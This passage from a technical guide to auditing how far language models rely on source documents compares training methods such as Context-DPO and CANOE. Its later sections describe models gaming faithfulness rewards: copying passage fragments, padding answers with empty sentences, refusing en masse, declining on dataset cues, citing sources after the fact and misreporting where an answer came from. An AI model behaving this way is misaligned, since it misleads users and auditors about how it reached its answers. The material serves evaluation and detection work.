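| Follows it | Answers anyway | 150 | 320 |
| Doesn't follow it | Declines | 100 | 20 |
| Doesn't follow it | Answers anyway | 100 | 30 |

After training, the number of items that pass both tests fell from 150 to 130, while the number on which the model answers whether or not the document contains the evidence more than doubled. When the evidence was removed from documents it had followed, the model declined to answer on half of them before training and on 29% after. The share of edited documents it followed rose from 60% to 90%, but much of that rise could come from a habit of picking a likely name out of the text.

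The fall from 150 to 130 may be due to chance. By McNemar's test, it is significant only if fewer than about 94 items switched between passing and failing. The net fall in abstention is large enough to be significant regardless of how individual items switched.

The trained model might still suit some products better. Let $s$ be the share of questions whose document contains the answer, and suppose that these documents all conflict with the model's memory. The trained model responds correctly more often if

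$$0.9s + 0.3(1-s) > 0.6s + 0.5(1-s)$$

which holds whenever $s$ is above 40%. If an unsupported answer does five times as much harm as a failure to follow a document, the threshold rises to 77%. A law firm that often asks about clauses a contract doesn't have could therefore be worse off with the trained model.

Training can easily produce this pattern when every training document contains the answer, because the model then never earns anything by declining.

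### Keeping the test apart from the training

Training and test items can share a question and its replacement answer, a fact with different replacements, or only the method of editing. An auditor who has the training data can list the subject and relation of each training fact (such as "Bobby Moore, citizenship") and check whether any of these pairs appear in her test items. Her test should also include a type of edit and a source of questions that the training didn't use.

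Model A's 90% might break down like this, again with invented numbers:

| Test items | Number | Followed before | Followed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that the training data also altered | 200 | 120 (60%) | 192 (96%) |
| New facts, with names swapped as in training | 200 | 120 (60%) | 184 (92%) |
| New facts, with a number changed, which training never did | 100 | 60 (60%) | 74 (74%) |

The gain is 36 points on facts from the training data and 14 points on the new type of edit. If the model will read contracts with unusual figures, 14 points is a better forecast than the overall 30, although that estimate comes from only 100 documents.

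An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* shows why the test has to differ from the training. The researchers trained models on maths problems with the true answer supplied in the prompt, then tested them with a random answer in its place. Unlike in a test of faithfulness to a source document, the models were not supposed to follow what the prompt supplied. Models rewarded only for correctness tended to write reasoning that supported the random answer. A model rewarded for reasoning that led logically from the question to an answer got over 80% of these problems right. If every test prompt had contained the true answer, as in training, the test could not have shown which models were solving the problems.

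Overlap between training and test data doesn't always inflate the scores much. *Encode Once, Answer Many* trained its document converter on general web text, then added the training questions of three of its test sets. The average word-overlap score on those sets rose only from 36.7 to 37.6 out of 100. An auditor with access to the training process can train the model without the overlapping data and see how far the score falls.

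### Training on altered passages

Longpre and colleagues trained a T5 model on Natural Questions with retrieved passages. For the new version, they added a name-swapped copy of every passage that contained the answer, which enlarged the training set by a quarter. The swapped copies make memorized answers costly, since the same question now has different right answers depending on the passage. These are the results, in percent:

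| Questions | Memorization ratio | Accuracy on unedited passages |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| New, but with answers that appeared in training | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| New, with answers that didn't | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA, a different dataset | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

The fall from 29.5% to 2.6% is the least informative result in the table because the model had trained on the same questions with swapped names, and the test swapped names by the same rule. The ratio also doesn't show how much the follow rate rose, since it leaves out "other" replies.

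Accuracy on unedited passages is better evidence because these passages contain no swap for the model to recognize. The model did better on questions whose answers it hadn't seen and on a dataset it hadn't trained on. It did worse on its own training questions, as expected if it relies less on what it memorized from them. But Longpre and colleagues didn't compare it with a model trained on a quarter more unedited passages, so part of the improvement may come from the additional training.

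Bi and colleagues' method, Context-DPO, trains on pairs of replies. Each input $x$ is a ConFiQA question with its altered passage. The preferred reply, $y_w$, sets out the chain of facts in the passage and ends with the document answer. The rejected reply, $y_l$, sets out the true chain and ends with the original answer. For the question about the head of state of Bobby Moore's country, the preferred reply ends with Željko Komšić and the rejected one with Charles III. A program builds both from sentence templates. For any reply $y$, let $r(y)$ be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training minus the logarithm of its probability under the original model, so that $r(y)$ is positive if training has made the reply more likely. The training then minimizes the average over all pairs of

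$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss goes down when the preferred reply becomes more likely than it was, and also when the rejected one becomes less likely. A model can therefore reduce it partly by learning to avoid familiar answers, which is one reason to include original documents in the audit.

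The share of document answers, in percent, rose in every model they trained:

| Model | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Multi-conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 → 92.3 | 45.4 → 54.3 | 38.8 → 52.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 → 69.7 | 30.6 → 54.6 | 21.7 → 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 → 78.6 | 21.7 → 48.7 | 14.1 → 46.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 → 74.3 | 21.7 → 61.2 | 10.0 → 54.9 |

The paper's summary describes these as improvements of 35% to 280%, which are averages of relative gains. The multi-conflict part, where Qwen2 started at only 10.0%, contributes most to its 280%. Qwen2's average gain is 45 percentage points.

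Training Llama 3 only to imitate the preferred replies barely raised its single-hop score, from 35.8% to 36.9%, so contrasting them with the rejected replies seems to matter.

Both the training pairs and the test came from ConFiQA, so these results show at best that the training carries over to new questions with the same kind of edit. Bi and colleagues also tested the models on name-swapped Natural Questions. After training, the share of Llama 3's replies containing the substitute rose from 60.7% to 98.4%, and the share containing the original answer fell from 69.5% to 8.5%. The two shares before training add up to 130%, so at least 30% of those replies contained both answers.

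Some of those earlier replies may have warned the user that the passage looked wrong. ConFiQA gives no credit for such replies, so a model can raise its score by dropping the warnings. An auditor whose users want to hear about conflicts should also count warnings before and after training.

### Gains on one test and losses on another

The results for Context-DPO look less favourable in a comparison by Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, who introduce a rival method called CANOE. They trained Llama 3 8B in several ways and recorded how often its replies contained the expected answer, in percent:

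| Llama 3 8B | ConFiQA questions, true passages | ConFiQA, altered passages | Natural Questions, names swapped | FaithEval, counterfactual part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.3 | 58.2 | 45.2 | 52.0 |
| Context-DPO | 59.5 | 72.9 | 62.3 | 37.5 |
| Imitation of CANOE's training answers | 59.9 | 70.3 | 65.7 | 43.0 |
| CANOE | 84.9 | 80.9 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

Context-DPO raised the score on ConFiQA by nearly 15 points and lowered it on FaithEval by almost as much. Qwen2.5 7B's score similarly rose from 61.0% to 70.6% on ConFiQA and fell from 56.1% to 45.7% on FaithEval. An auditor who ran only ConFiQA would have concluded that both models had become more faithful.

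The two tests differ in subject, answer format and type of edit, and any of these could explain the fall. Training on name swaps may not have taught the model to accept a false explanation, or it may have made the model worse at answering multiple-choice questions. Asking the trained model the same questions without a passage would help tell these two explanations apart, because a format problem should also lower its score without the passage.

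After Context-DPO training, Llama 3 gave the expected answer for 59.5% of the true passages and 72.9% of the altered ones. This is odd because a model that simply followed its documents should do at least as well when they are true and its memory can help. The model may have learned to favour unfamiliar answers, because every passage in its training was altered. However, imitation training on CANOE's data, half of which is true, produced a similar pair of scores, and Qwen2.5 still did better on the true passages. The cause may lie in the test questions or the scoring.

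Scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable, so a trained model's score from one and an untrained model's score from the other can't show how much training helped. Si and colleagues' untrained Llama 3 gave the document answer to 69.7% of ConFiQA's single-hop questions, while Bi and colleagues' gave it to only 35.8%. The stricter rule about replies that mention the original answer probably accounts for some of the difference, and the prompts may also contribute.

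### How CANOE's training works

GPT-4o wrote CANOE's 10,000 questions and their passages from facts in Wikidata, a public database. In 2,000 of the questions, the passage states the answer outright. Another 2,000 require following a chain of two to four facts, and 1,000 combine up to three passages in random order. The other 5,000 are versions of these three types in which a similar but false name replaces the answer.

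The model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. Three rules each award one point or none:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{proxy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

- *Accuracy*: the short answer exactly matches the document answer.
- *Proxy*: when the long answer replaces the passage, the model can still work out the right short answer from it.
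- *Format*: the reply labels its parts correctly.

The model writes several candidate replies to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward uses no support checker or human ratings.

A model that answers a familiar question from memory, in the right format, will usually earn three points on a true passage but only one on a counterfactual version. That difference pushes the model to rely on the passage. Si and colleagues added the proxy rule after finding that training on short answers alone led models to copy spans of text. The rule checks only whether the long answer contains the needed fact, so the model loses no points if the rest comes from memory or is made up.

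### Format, reading or faithfulness

ConFiQA is a weak test of CANOE because the two use very similar facts. Si and colleagues used the same list of the most-visited Wikipedia pages and the same 41 relations as Bi and colleagues. The edits differ, since GPT-4o wrote CANOE's counterfactual passages from the false fact, whereas a program made ConFiQA's by swapping the names in finished passages. But training on thousands of false statements about the citizenship or birthplace of famous people is good practice for ConFiQA.

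Part of the reported gain also comes from a change in format. With true passages, exact match rose 71.3 points, from 11.4% to 82.7%, while the share of replies containing the right answer rose 25.6 points. The untrained model evidently put many correct answers inside longer replies, which exact match rejects. Training narrowed the gap between the two measures from 47.9 points to 2.2, which accounts for 45.7 of the 71.3 points. This change in format is expected, because the accuracy rule rewards only exact matches.

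Bi and colleagues saw the same effect without training the model. Their better prompt raised Llama 2's exact match on single-hop questions from 0.5% to 54.7%, while its share of document answers rose by less than 16 points. An auditor should compare two models by exact match only if both already answer in the required format.

CANOE still helped when answers were scored by containment, which removes most of the format effect. But Llama 3 gained about as much on true passages (25.6 points) as on altered ones (22.7), and Qwen2.5 7B gained about 15 points on true passages and 14 on altered ones. If training had mainly taught these models to prefer the document to their memory, they should have gained more on the altered passages, because the document and memory agree on the true ones. The nearly equal gains look more like a general improvement in finding and stating answers.

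Qwen2.5 14B, by contrast, gained 27.1 points on true passages and 40.1 on altered ones, so about 13 points of the second gain seem specific to conflicts between the passage and the model's memory. A larger model may have memorized more answers that the training has to overcome.

Si and colleagues' own comparison supports the same conclusion. They replaced the 5,000 counterfactual passages with true ones and trained again. Averaged over five short-answer tests, three of which use altered documents, Llama 3 scored 51.9% untrained, 67.8% with true passages only, and 73.1% with the usual mix of true and counterfactual passages. Three quarters of the gain therefore didn't require counterfactual training. A breakdown by test would show whether the remaining quarter came mainly from the tests with altered documents, as it should if counterfactual training makes models more faithful.

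The best evidence that CANOE made the model more faithful is the rise from 52.0% to 74.6% on FaithEval, whose questions, passages and format differ from those in the training data. Context-DPO and imitation training both lowered that score, so training doesn't automatically raise it.

However, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* shows that FaithEval scores can rise a great deal without any training on conflicts. Its researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,600 questions from eight ordinary reading tests, none of them FaithEval, and then tried 300 of FaithEval's counterfactual questions:

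| Training reward | FaithEval | Average of the eight reading tests | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 28.2% | 32.8% | 33.3% |
| Exact match | 61.8% | 62.1% | 50.7% |
| Exact match and the support question | 70.4% | 57.0% | 24.2% |

For the support question, the researchers ask the model itself whether the passage supports its answer, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to "yes". They put the two rewards on the same scale before adding them.

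Most of the improvement, 33.6 of 42.2 points, came from rewarding correct answers about ordinary passages. The starting model hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions, and its score of 28.2% is about what guessing would give with three to five options. Much of its progress may therefore have been in learning to do the task at all. The support question added the other 8.6 points. Treating the two results as separate samples of 300 gives a 95% range of roughly 1 to 16 points for this gain, so the benefit is probably real but could be small.

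Training also made the model less accurate than the untrained model on DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic. This may be because a judge checking whether the passage supports a calculated number doesn't find that number in the passage and rates the answer as unsupported. An auditor who looked only at FaithEval would have missed this loss of accuracy, which matters for contracts and medical records because they are full of figures that readers need to combine.

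None of these headline results measures whether the model declines to answer when the evidence has been removed from the document. One example from Si and colleagues suggests that this could matter. Asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the untrained Qwen model replied that the passages didn't mention it. The CANOE version answered "Opa!", because a character in the American sitcom *Three's Company* shouts it while breaking plates, and added that the word often expresses joy. Si and colleagues count the untrained model's reply as wrong and present CANOE's as an improvement. A stricter reader could prefer the refusal, since a sitcom line is weak evidence about Greek customs. Every question in CANOE's training data has an answer in its passage.

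### Whether the memory answers survived

Training on thousands of false passages might teach a model some of the falsehoods, such as that Bobby Moore was American, as well as teaching it to read. Its follow rate on altered documents containing those falsehoods would then rise even if it ignored the documents. Repeating the no-document probe on the facts used in training would show whether this had happened.

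Published checks usually use questions about facts other than those altered in the documents. Bi and colleagues ran TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, on each model before and after Context-DPO. On its main measure, Llama 2 fell from 32.9% to 31.7% and Mistral from 54.7% to 52.7%, while Llama 3 and Qwen2 rose slightly. They conclude that the training doesn't harm what a model can do without a document. The small changes support this conclusion for general knowledge, but TruthfulQA has no questions about footballers' citizenship, so it can't detect damage to the model's knowledge of the altered facts.

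Si and colleagues came closer to the proper control by asking FaithEval's questions without the passages. They report that CANOE was as accurate as the untrained models. The rise on FaithEval therefore can't be due to the models forgetting the science, which makes it more convincing than the rise on ConFiQA. The facts from CANOE's training data would still need a separate test.

### Tests that only the document can answer

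*Encode Once, Answer Many* has the most varied set of probes among these studies. The developers train its document converter, CLIK, by comparing two copies of the same model. One copy reads the document, and the other gets only the extra weights CLIK produces from it. Training pulls the second copy's word probabilities towards the first's, so the second copy also learns the first's mistakes. If the first copy answered from memory instead of from the document, the second would learn to do the same.

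They ran the probes on the model without the document, with the document in the prompt, and with CLIK, as well as on two rival converters. These are the results, in percent:

| Probe | No document | Document in prompt | Doc-to-LoRA | SHINE | CLIK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired invented values, one copy right | 0.4 | 93.8 | 43.2 | 53.2 | 72.5 |
| Paired invented values, both copies right | 0.0 | 88.6 | 22.8 | 34.9 | 56.3 |
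| Facts about fictional subjects | 1.3 | 91.4 | 44.9 | 54.6 | 67.4 |
| Strong conflict, document answer | 0.0 | 84.7 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 56.1 |
| Strong conflict, memory answer | 100.0 | 11.9 | 55.4 | 43.0 | 32.4 |

In the column without a document, the model almost never guesses an invented value and gives the memory answer to every conflict question, which confirms that the probes work as intended. Any document answer under CLIK must therefore have come through the converted document.

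Scoring the copies in pairs also separates methods more clearly than scoring them individually. Doc-to-LoRA gets 43.2% of individual copies right, but gets both copies right in only 22.8% of pairs. No method gives the other copy's value more than 0.8% of the time, so the errors are mostly lost information rather than confusion between the two documents.

CLIK gives the memory answer to about a third of the conflict questions, partly because the conversion loses many facts. Even on fictional subjects, where the model has no memory to compete with the document, CLIK fails 32.6% of the time, compared with 43.9% on strong conflicts. The 11-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much memory adds to the failure rate, because the two probes use different facts. With the document in the prompt, the difference is about 7 points. Better conversion would therefore probably raise CLIK's follow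 rate more than training the model to rely less on its memory.

The researchers also tested CLIK with the wrong document by converting an unrelated passage into extra weights before asking the questions. CLIK answered 17.5% correctly, close to the model's 18.4% with no document. It used material from the unrelated passage in 5.4% of its answers, compared with 6.3% when that passage was in the prompt. On general-knowledge questions unrelated to the document, it kept 96.4% of the original model's accuracy. These checks show that the extra weights mostly don't affect answers to questions unrelated to the converted document.

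In this swap, the researchers treat the model's accuracy without a document as ideal, so the model passes if it answers from memory as well as it did without one. An auditor who has told a model to use only the document would want it to decline all of these questions. To test faithfulness with this swap, she has to add that instruction and count abstentions instead of correct answers.

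## How a model can pass the test without relying on the source

A model can score well on most of the measures in an audit without using the document as the auditor hopes. Published experiments point to four ways this can happen:

| What the model does | What it satisfies | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies text from the document | Support checkers, and the follow rate if it copies the right name | Removing the answer but leaving similar names, or asking for something the text doesn't spell out |
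| Decides whether to answer by the kind of document | Accuracy and abstention rates, if each comes from a different dataset | Giving it both versions of the same document |
| Answers first and adds a citation afterwards | Checks that the cited document supports the answer | Planting the answer's words in another document, or altering the cited fact |
| Reports that the answer came from the document | A user who asks where it came from | Asking after an altered document, when the answer itself reveals the source |

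### Copying

CANOE's developers met the problem in an early version. Si and colleagues had rewarded only correct short answers, using GRPO, the standard reinforcement learning method that CANOE adapts. These are the average scores for Llama 3 8B, out of 100:

| Training | Short-answer tests | Long answers: support score | Long answers: quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 66.6 | 64.3 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 66.6 | withheld | 23.5 |
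| CANOE | 73.1 | 74.6 | 79.7 |

The model's score on short answers rose by nearly 15 points. But it had learned to copy a few words from the text as its whole reply, even when the task called for a summary or an explanation. GPT-4o rated the quality of these replies far below that of the untrained model's. Si and colleagues did not report the support score because this kind of copying inflates it. The checker looks for statements that the document doesn't support, and a fragment copied from the document rarely contains one.

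Altered documents may not reveal this habit either, because a model that repeats the first city in the edited Curie passage still gives the document answer. Besides removing the birthplace, the auditor can ask for something the passage implies but doesn't state. According to the passage, Curie was born in 1867 and left for Paris in 1891, 24 years later. If the auditor changes 1867 to 1861 and asks how many years passed between the two events, the answer becomes 30, which the model can't copy from the text.

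### Why support checkers favour copied sentences

Copying mostly avoids the errors a model can make when it writes its own sentences, and Pham and colleagues measured how much this helps in longer answers. They count a sentence as copied if at least half its words fall within runs of five or more words that match the passages exactly, and as authored otherwise. On ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, the checker found Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences unsupported 3.7 times as often as its copied ones. Human annotators of another set of answers found 12.2% of authored sentences unsupported and only 1.9% of copied ones, so the difference isn't just a bias in the checker.

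If $s_a$ and $s_c$ are the shares of authored and copied sentences that the checker supports, and $\rho$ is the share of sentences that are copied, then the reward for an answer is on average

$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Suppose the checker marks as supported 85% of the sentences a model writes itself and 97% of those it copies. Raising the copied share from 40% to 80% increases the reward from 89.8% to 94.6%, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

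The model quickly learned to pass the test this way during training. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, in percent except for length. An "empty" sentence is one that the checker accepts given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

| Training reward | Reward reached | Copied words | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
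| None (untrained) | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 |
| Support only | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| Support, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 |
| Support, with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 |

Each penalty blocked one way of passing the test without relying on the source, but the model then used another. With the penalty for copying, the model stopped quoting but declined almost two thirds of the questions, and most of the sentences it did write were empty of content. An auditor who measured only the share of copied text would have concluded that the problem was solved.

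Pham and colleagues' own method, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A copied, empty or unsupported sentence earns nothing. Any other sentence earns

$$\phi(p) = 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

where $p$ is the checker's probability that the passages support it. The credit is zero at $p = 0.5$, about 0.58 at $p = 0.75$, and 1 when the checker is certain. Training then compares each sentence with all the sentences from eight answers to the same question, and reinforces those with above-average credit.

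Ordinary GRPO compares whole answers, so it can reinforce a copied sentence because of the good sentences around it. In samples from the untrained models, it would have reinforced 75.5% of the supported authored sentences whose probability it changed, but also 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones. In one example, an answer contains a supported authored sentence, a copied one and an empty one. GRPO reinforces all three equally, whereas the new method reinforces the first and discourages the other two.

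The researchers trained four models of up to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five datasets, three of which they hadn't used in training. At the median, the share of unsupported authored sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones per answer rose by 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals fell below the untrained model's level in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Training with the full method lowered Qwen3.5-9B's copied share from 28.1% to 22.2%, while training without the rule against copying raised it to 33.3%.

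Human annotators confirmed that Llama-3.1-8B improved on 250 questions, with the share of unsupported sentences falling from 33.2% before training to 24.8% after. This drop of about a quarter is smaller than the drop of more than a third measured with the automatic judge for the same model and dataset. Two judge models that compared whole answers rated the trained and untrained models about equally.

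The method matches strings, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. The trained models also refuse less often, even when the passages don't contain the answer, so an auditor should test them on documents with the evidence removed. A sentence the model wrote from memory gets full credit if the passages happen to support it. The auditor can distinguish it from a sentence taken from the passages only by altering the document.

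### The case for copying more

Some researchers deliberately train models to copy. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined answers from six models, in which people had marked the unsupported words, and found that the models that copied more had fewer such words. The researchers then prompted models to build answers largely out of quotations, kept the candidates that did best on support, relevance and fluency, and used preference training to favour them over ordinary answers. The procedure needed only 365 questions with documents.

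After this training, Llama 3 8B scored 92.8% on FaithEval's counterfactual questions, compared with 80.2% for Context-DPO and 71.4% for CANOE in the same set of runs. On ConFiQA's altered single-hop passages, it scored 83.6%, compared with 64.3% for CANOE. Average accuracy on original documents also rose across three models, from 90.3% to 95.7%, so the models hadn't merely learned to avoid familiar answers.

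The FaithEval result is less impressive than it looks, because 241 of the training examples came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues removed those questions from the test, but their model had still been trained on the same kind of question and passage, while the models trained with rival methods had not. They also report 80.2% for Context-DPO, more than twice the 37.5% that Si and colleagues recorded for the same method and base model, so scores evidently depend heavily on the setup. The ConFiQA comparison with CANOE is better evidence, since Long and colleagues didn't train on ConFiQA.

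They also argue that their training makes a model rely on its document, and they support this by tracing the source of each token in its reasoning. But the tracing counts any token that appears in the document as document knowledge, so a model that quotes more will score higher whether or not it relies on what it quotes.

The disagreement with Pham and colleagues is partly about what users want. A lawyer who asks what a contract says about late payment may prefer the clause itself, which she can find and check. Pham and colleagues accept this, and note that an ordinary support reward already produces quotation. But someone who asks for an explanation drawn from five pages learns little from a 14-word excerpt. Long and colleagues also warn that a model trained to copy may reproduce a biased or incorrect source word for word.

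In an audit, the copied share alone is weak evidence that a model is using the document. The model is using it if it quotes the right clause for each question, but not if it quotes the same prominent sentence every time. Long and colleagues' main results cover original and altered documents, both of which contain the answer. An auditor would have to remove the answer to find out whether their models then quote something irrelevant.

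### Cues to the data source

A model can learn when to decline by recognizing what kind of document it has, without checking whether the answer is there. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* shows this with a training experiment. When the document lacked the evidence, the researchers gave a reply +1 for declining and −1 for answering. When it had the evidence, they gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for declining. These rewards match the desired behaviour well, and the researchers kept them the same while varying where the training documents came from.

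In one run, the answerable examples were all single-hop and the unanswerable ones all multi-hop. Another run reversed this. A third used both versions of each document, drawn from both sources. These are the error rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Training examples | Multi-hop: declines with evidence | Multi-hop: answers without it | Single-hop: declines with evidence | Single-hop: answers without it |
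|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 6.5 | 56.6 | 6.0 | 45.4 |
| Answerable single-hop, unanswerable multi-hop | 95.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 83.2 |
| Answerable multi-hop, unanswerable single-hop | 2.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 | 1.4 |
| Both versions of each document | 10.6 | 18.1 | 7.7 | 13.7 |

The model in the second row answers when the document looks single-hop and declines when it looks multi-hop. Of 1,000 multi-hop questions with sufficient documents, it declined 956 and got the other 44 wrong.

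An auditor could easily have passed this model. If her test had mixed its sources in the same way as the training data, she would have found 91.6% accuracy on answerable questions and 96.7% abstention on unanswerable ones, each the model's best result on that set of questions. Tests of general ability wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 36.1% to 35.5%, and its score on a test of following instructions rose. But its strict pair score, which requires a correct answer when the evidence is present and abstention when it is absent, was 0.0% on multi-hop questions and 14.7% on single-hop ones.

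The experiment doesn't show which cue the model used. The multi-hop questions come with several passages and the single-hop questions come with one, so length or layout would be enough to tell them apart. The model also applied the cue to documents from a source it hadn't trained on. With ConFiQA's evidence-removed passages, it answered 83.2% of the questions in the original subset and 85.2% in the counterfactual subset, about the same as on the single-hop set.

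Training on both versions of each document removes the cue, because the dataset no longer predicts the right response. The strict pair score rose from 30.0% to 61.0% on multi-hop questions and from 39.5% to 75.3% on single-hop ones. It also rose on ConFiQA, from 45.1% to 76.0% with original documents and from 19.1% to 42.4% with counterfactual ones.

Mismatched data doesn't always do this much damage. Qwen3-4B, trained on answerable single-hop and unanswerable multi-hop examples, declined only 9.6% of the answerable multi-hop questions. Its strict pair scores on both sets were better than before training but worse than after training on paired documents.

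Pairing may also leave a subtler cue. In the single-hop pairs, a language model rewrote the insufficient copy and left the sufficient one alone. A model in training could therefore learn to decline in response to rewritten prose or a vague phrase such as "a city". The test documents came from the same procedure, so this habit would also raise the model's test score. An auditor can check for this by having the same language model reword a similar amount of text in the sufficient document while keeping the answer. If the model under test starts declining these questions too, it is reacting at least partly to the rewriting.

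### Citations added afterwards

A cited document can support an answer, and so pass a support check, even if it played no part in producing that answer. Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages that agree with it, so the cited pages play no part in writing it. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. Other systems have the documents from the start and cite them while answering, so their citations may or may not reflect what the model used.

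Command R+, the model behind their penguin example, belongs to the second group. It received a question with five Wikipedia passages, predicted which were relevant and which it should cite, and wrote an answer, first without citations and then with them. In the planted-phrase test described earlier, Wallat and colleagues used three kinds of passage:

| Passage that received the phrase | Number of questions | Model cited it for the phrase |
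|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 1,344 | 12% |
| Relevant according to the model, but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The old phrase could be found in the new answer only 63% to 70% of the time, and the 12% is calculated from those cases alone (116 of 936). The planted phrases averaged two to four tokens and came without a statement that could support the answer, so a model that selects citations by content had no basis for citing them.

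Wallat and colleagues summarize their result as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. This goes further than their experiment shows, because it measures only how often a model cites a passage after a phrase has been planted in it. The passage the model originally cited was still in the prompt, so the model may have drawn on it and also cited the doctored passage because the words matched. The extra citation would then be careless, but the answer would still have come from a source. It is still unknown how many of the model's ordinary citations have nothing to do with its answers.

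An auditor can test the citation more directly by altering the fact in the cited passage and leaving the other passages alone. Say the model has answered "Warsaw" and cited passage 2, which she now changes to give Lublin. The new reply could be:

- *"Lublin", citing passage 2.* The answer followed the cited passage.
- *"Warsaw", citing passage 2.* The citation is now wrong, and any competent support checker will reject it.
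- *"Warsaw", citing passage 4.* Either passage 4 also supports Warsaw and the model used it, or the model settled on Warsaw and looked for a match.
- *"Warsaw", with no citation.* The model probably answered from memory and didn't pretend otherwise, which Wallat and colleagues regard as faithful.

She can resolve the third case by also altering passage 4. If the model then answers Warsaw and cites passage 5, which only mentions the city in passing, it is almost certainly choosing citations to fit an answer it already has.

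### Asking the model where its answer came from

It would be simpler to ask the model whether its answer came from the document. *Context or Knowledge* examines what determines the model's reply to that question. The researchers gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question, then asked whether their answer came from the document ("context") or from what the model already knew ("knowledge"). Asked for the capital of France, a model given the document "The capital of France is Tokyo" would answer "Tokyo" and report "context". If the document was about the capital of Canada instead, it would answer "Paris" and report "knowledge".

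These reports look sensible, but a model could produce them in several ways. It might look back at the document for the answer, judge whether it knows the answer, or draw on some trace of how it produced the answer.

To separate these possibilities, the researchers edited the models' key-value cache, which stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each token in each layer. A model uses these lists when it processes later tokens. After a model had answered "Tokyo", the researchers replaced the part of the cache that held the document with the part from a run about Canada, then asked for the source. They left the entries for the question and the answer unchanged.

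The report never changed in any of the four models. The models had access to the new document, since they quoted it correctly when asked. The reverse swap had no effect either. A model that had answered "Paris" with an irrelevant document still reported "knowledge" after the researchers replaced that document with one stating that Paris is the capital of France. So the models didn't produce the report by checking whether the document supported the answer.

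The researchers then left the document alone and instead replaced the cache entries for the question and answer. They took two runs in which a model had answered "Paris", one with a supporting document and one with "Snow melted slowly on the hills". When they copied the question-and-answer entries from the first run into the second, the model's report changed from "knowledge" to "context" every time, even though the second run's document was still the sentence about snow. Comparing the answer with the model's own knowledge can't explain the change, because the answer was "Paris" in both runs.

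The report therefore depends on a trace the model leaves while it answers. That trace seems to be connected to the choice of source. The researchers calculated the average difference between the cached values in runs with supporting documents and runs with irrelevant ones, then shifted the cached values by twice that difference while the models answered. In the two smaller models, the shift towards memory changed 71% and 51% of the answers from the document's answer to the remembered one, against the prompt's instructions.

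These results don't show that a model's report is a reliable record of its source. The trace may register only that a supporting document was present. In the run with the true document, the model had already learned that Paris is the capital of France and might have said so without the document, yet it reported "context". The researchers tried to distinguish whether evidence was available from whether the model used it, but couldn't. They also kept only runs in which the answer and the report matched what they expected for that document, so the perfect scores show what changes a report, not how often reports are right.

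An auditor can't reproduce the swap by editing the document in a transcript and keeping the answer, because the model would process the question and answer again and build a new trace. But she can check the model's reports by altering documents and asking, after each answer, which source it used. If the passage says "Lublin" and the model answers "Warsaw" but reports that it used the passage, the report is false. She needs enough items where the model still answers from memory, because a model that always reports "the passage" will be right whenever it follows the altered document.

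### What changed and unchanged answers can mean

A model can read the source correctly and still give the old answer if the edit left that answer elsewhere in the document. For example, a contract may give a notice period of 60 days in both clause 4 and a schedule. If the auditor changes only clause 4 to 90 days, a model that answers "60" may have taken it from the schedule, but the scoring will count the answer as coming from memory if the model also gives 60 without the contract. The auditor can search for every mention of the old value, but the search will miss a schedule that implies the same period by giving only a start date and an end date.

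Removing every mention still doesn't show whether the model used the original text. It may have taken "Warsaw" from the original passage, then answered "Warsaw" from memory after the edit because "Lublin" was implausible. Wallat and colleagues allow for this in their conditions for a faithful citation: when someone alters the cited information, the model may change its statement or keep it based on other evidence or memory. An unchanged answer shows that the model didn't need the original sentence to produce that answer, but the model may still have used it.

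A changed answer can also mislead, because an edit may disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the fact it changes. Longpre and colleagues' T5 model gave a fair number of stray answers even after alias swaps, which leave the facts alone. Long answers change even more easily. Wallat and colleagues only added a short phrase to one passage, and in 30% to 37% of cases they could no longer find the original phrase in the new answer. Some of those answers may have made the same point in other words. An auditor who counts every difference between two long answers as evidence of reliance on the document will overestimate that reliance. It is safer to count only answers that change to the value the edited document supports, and to run a harmless edit of the same size for comparison.

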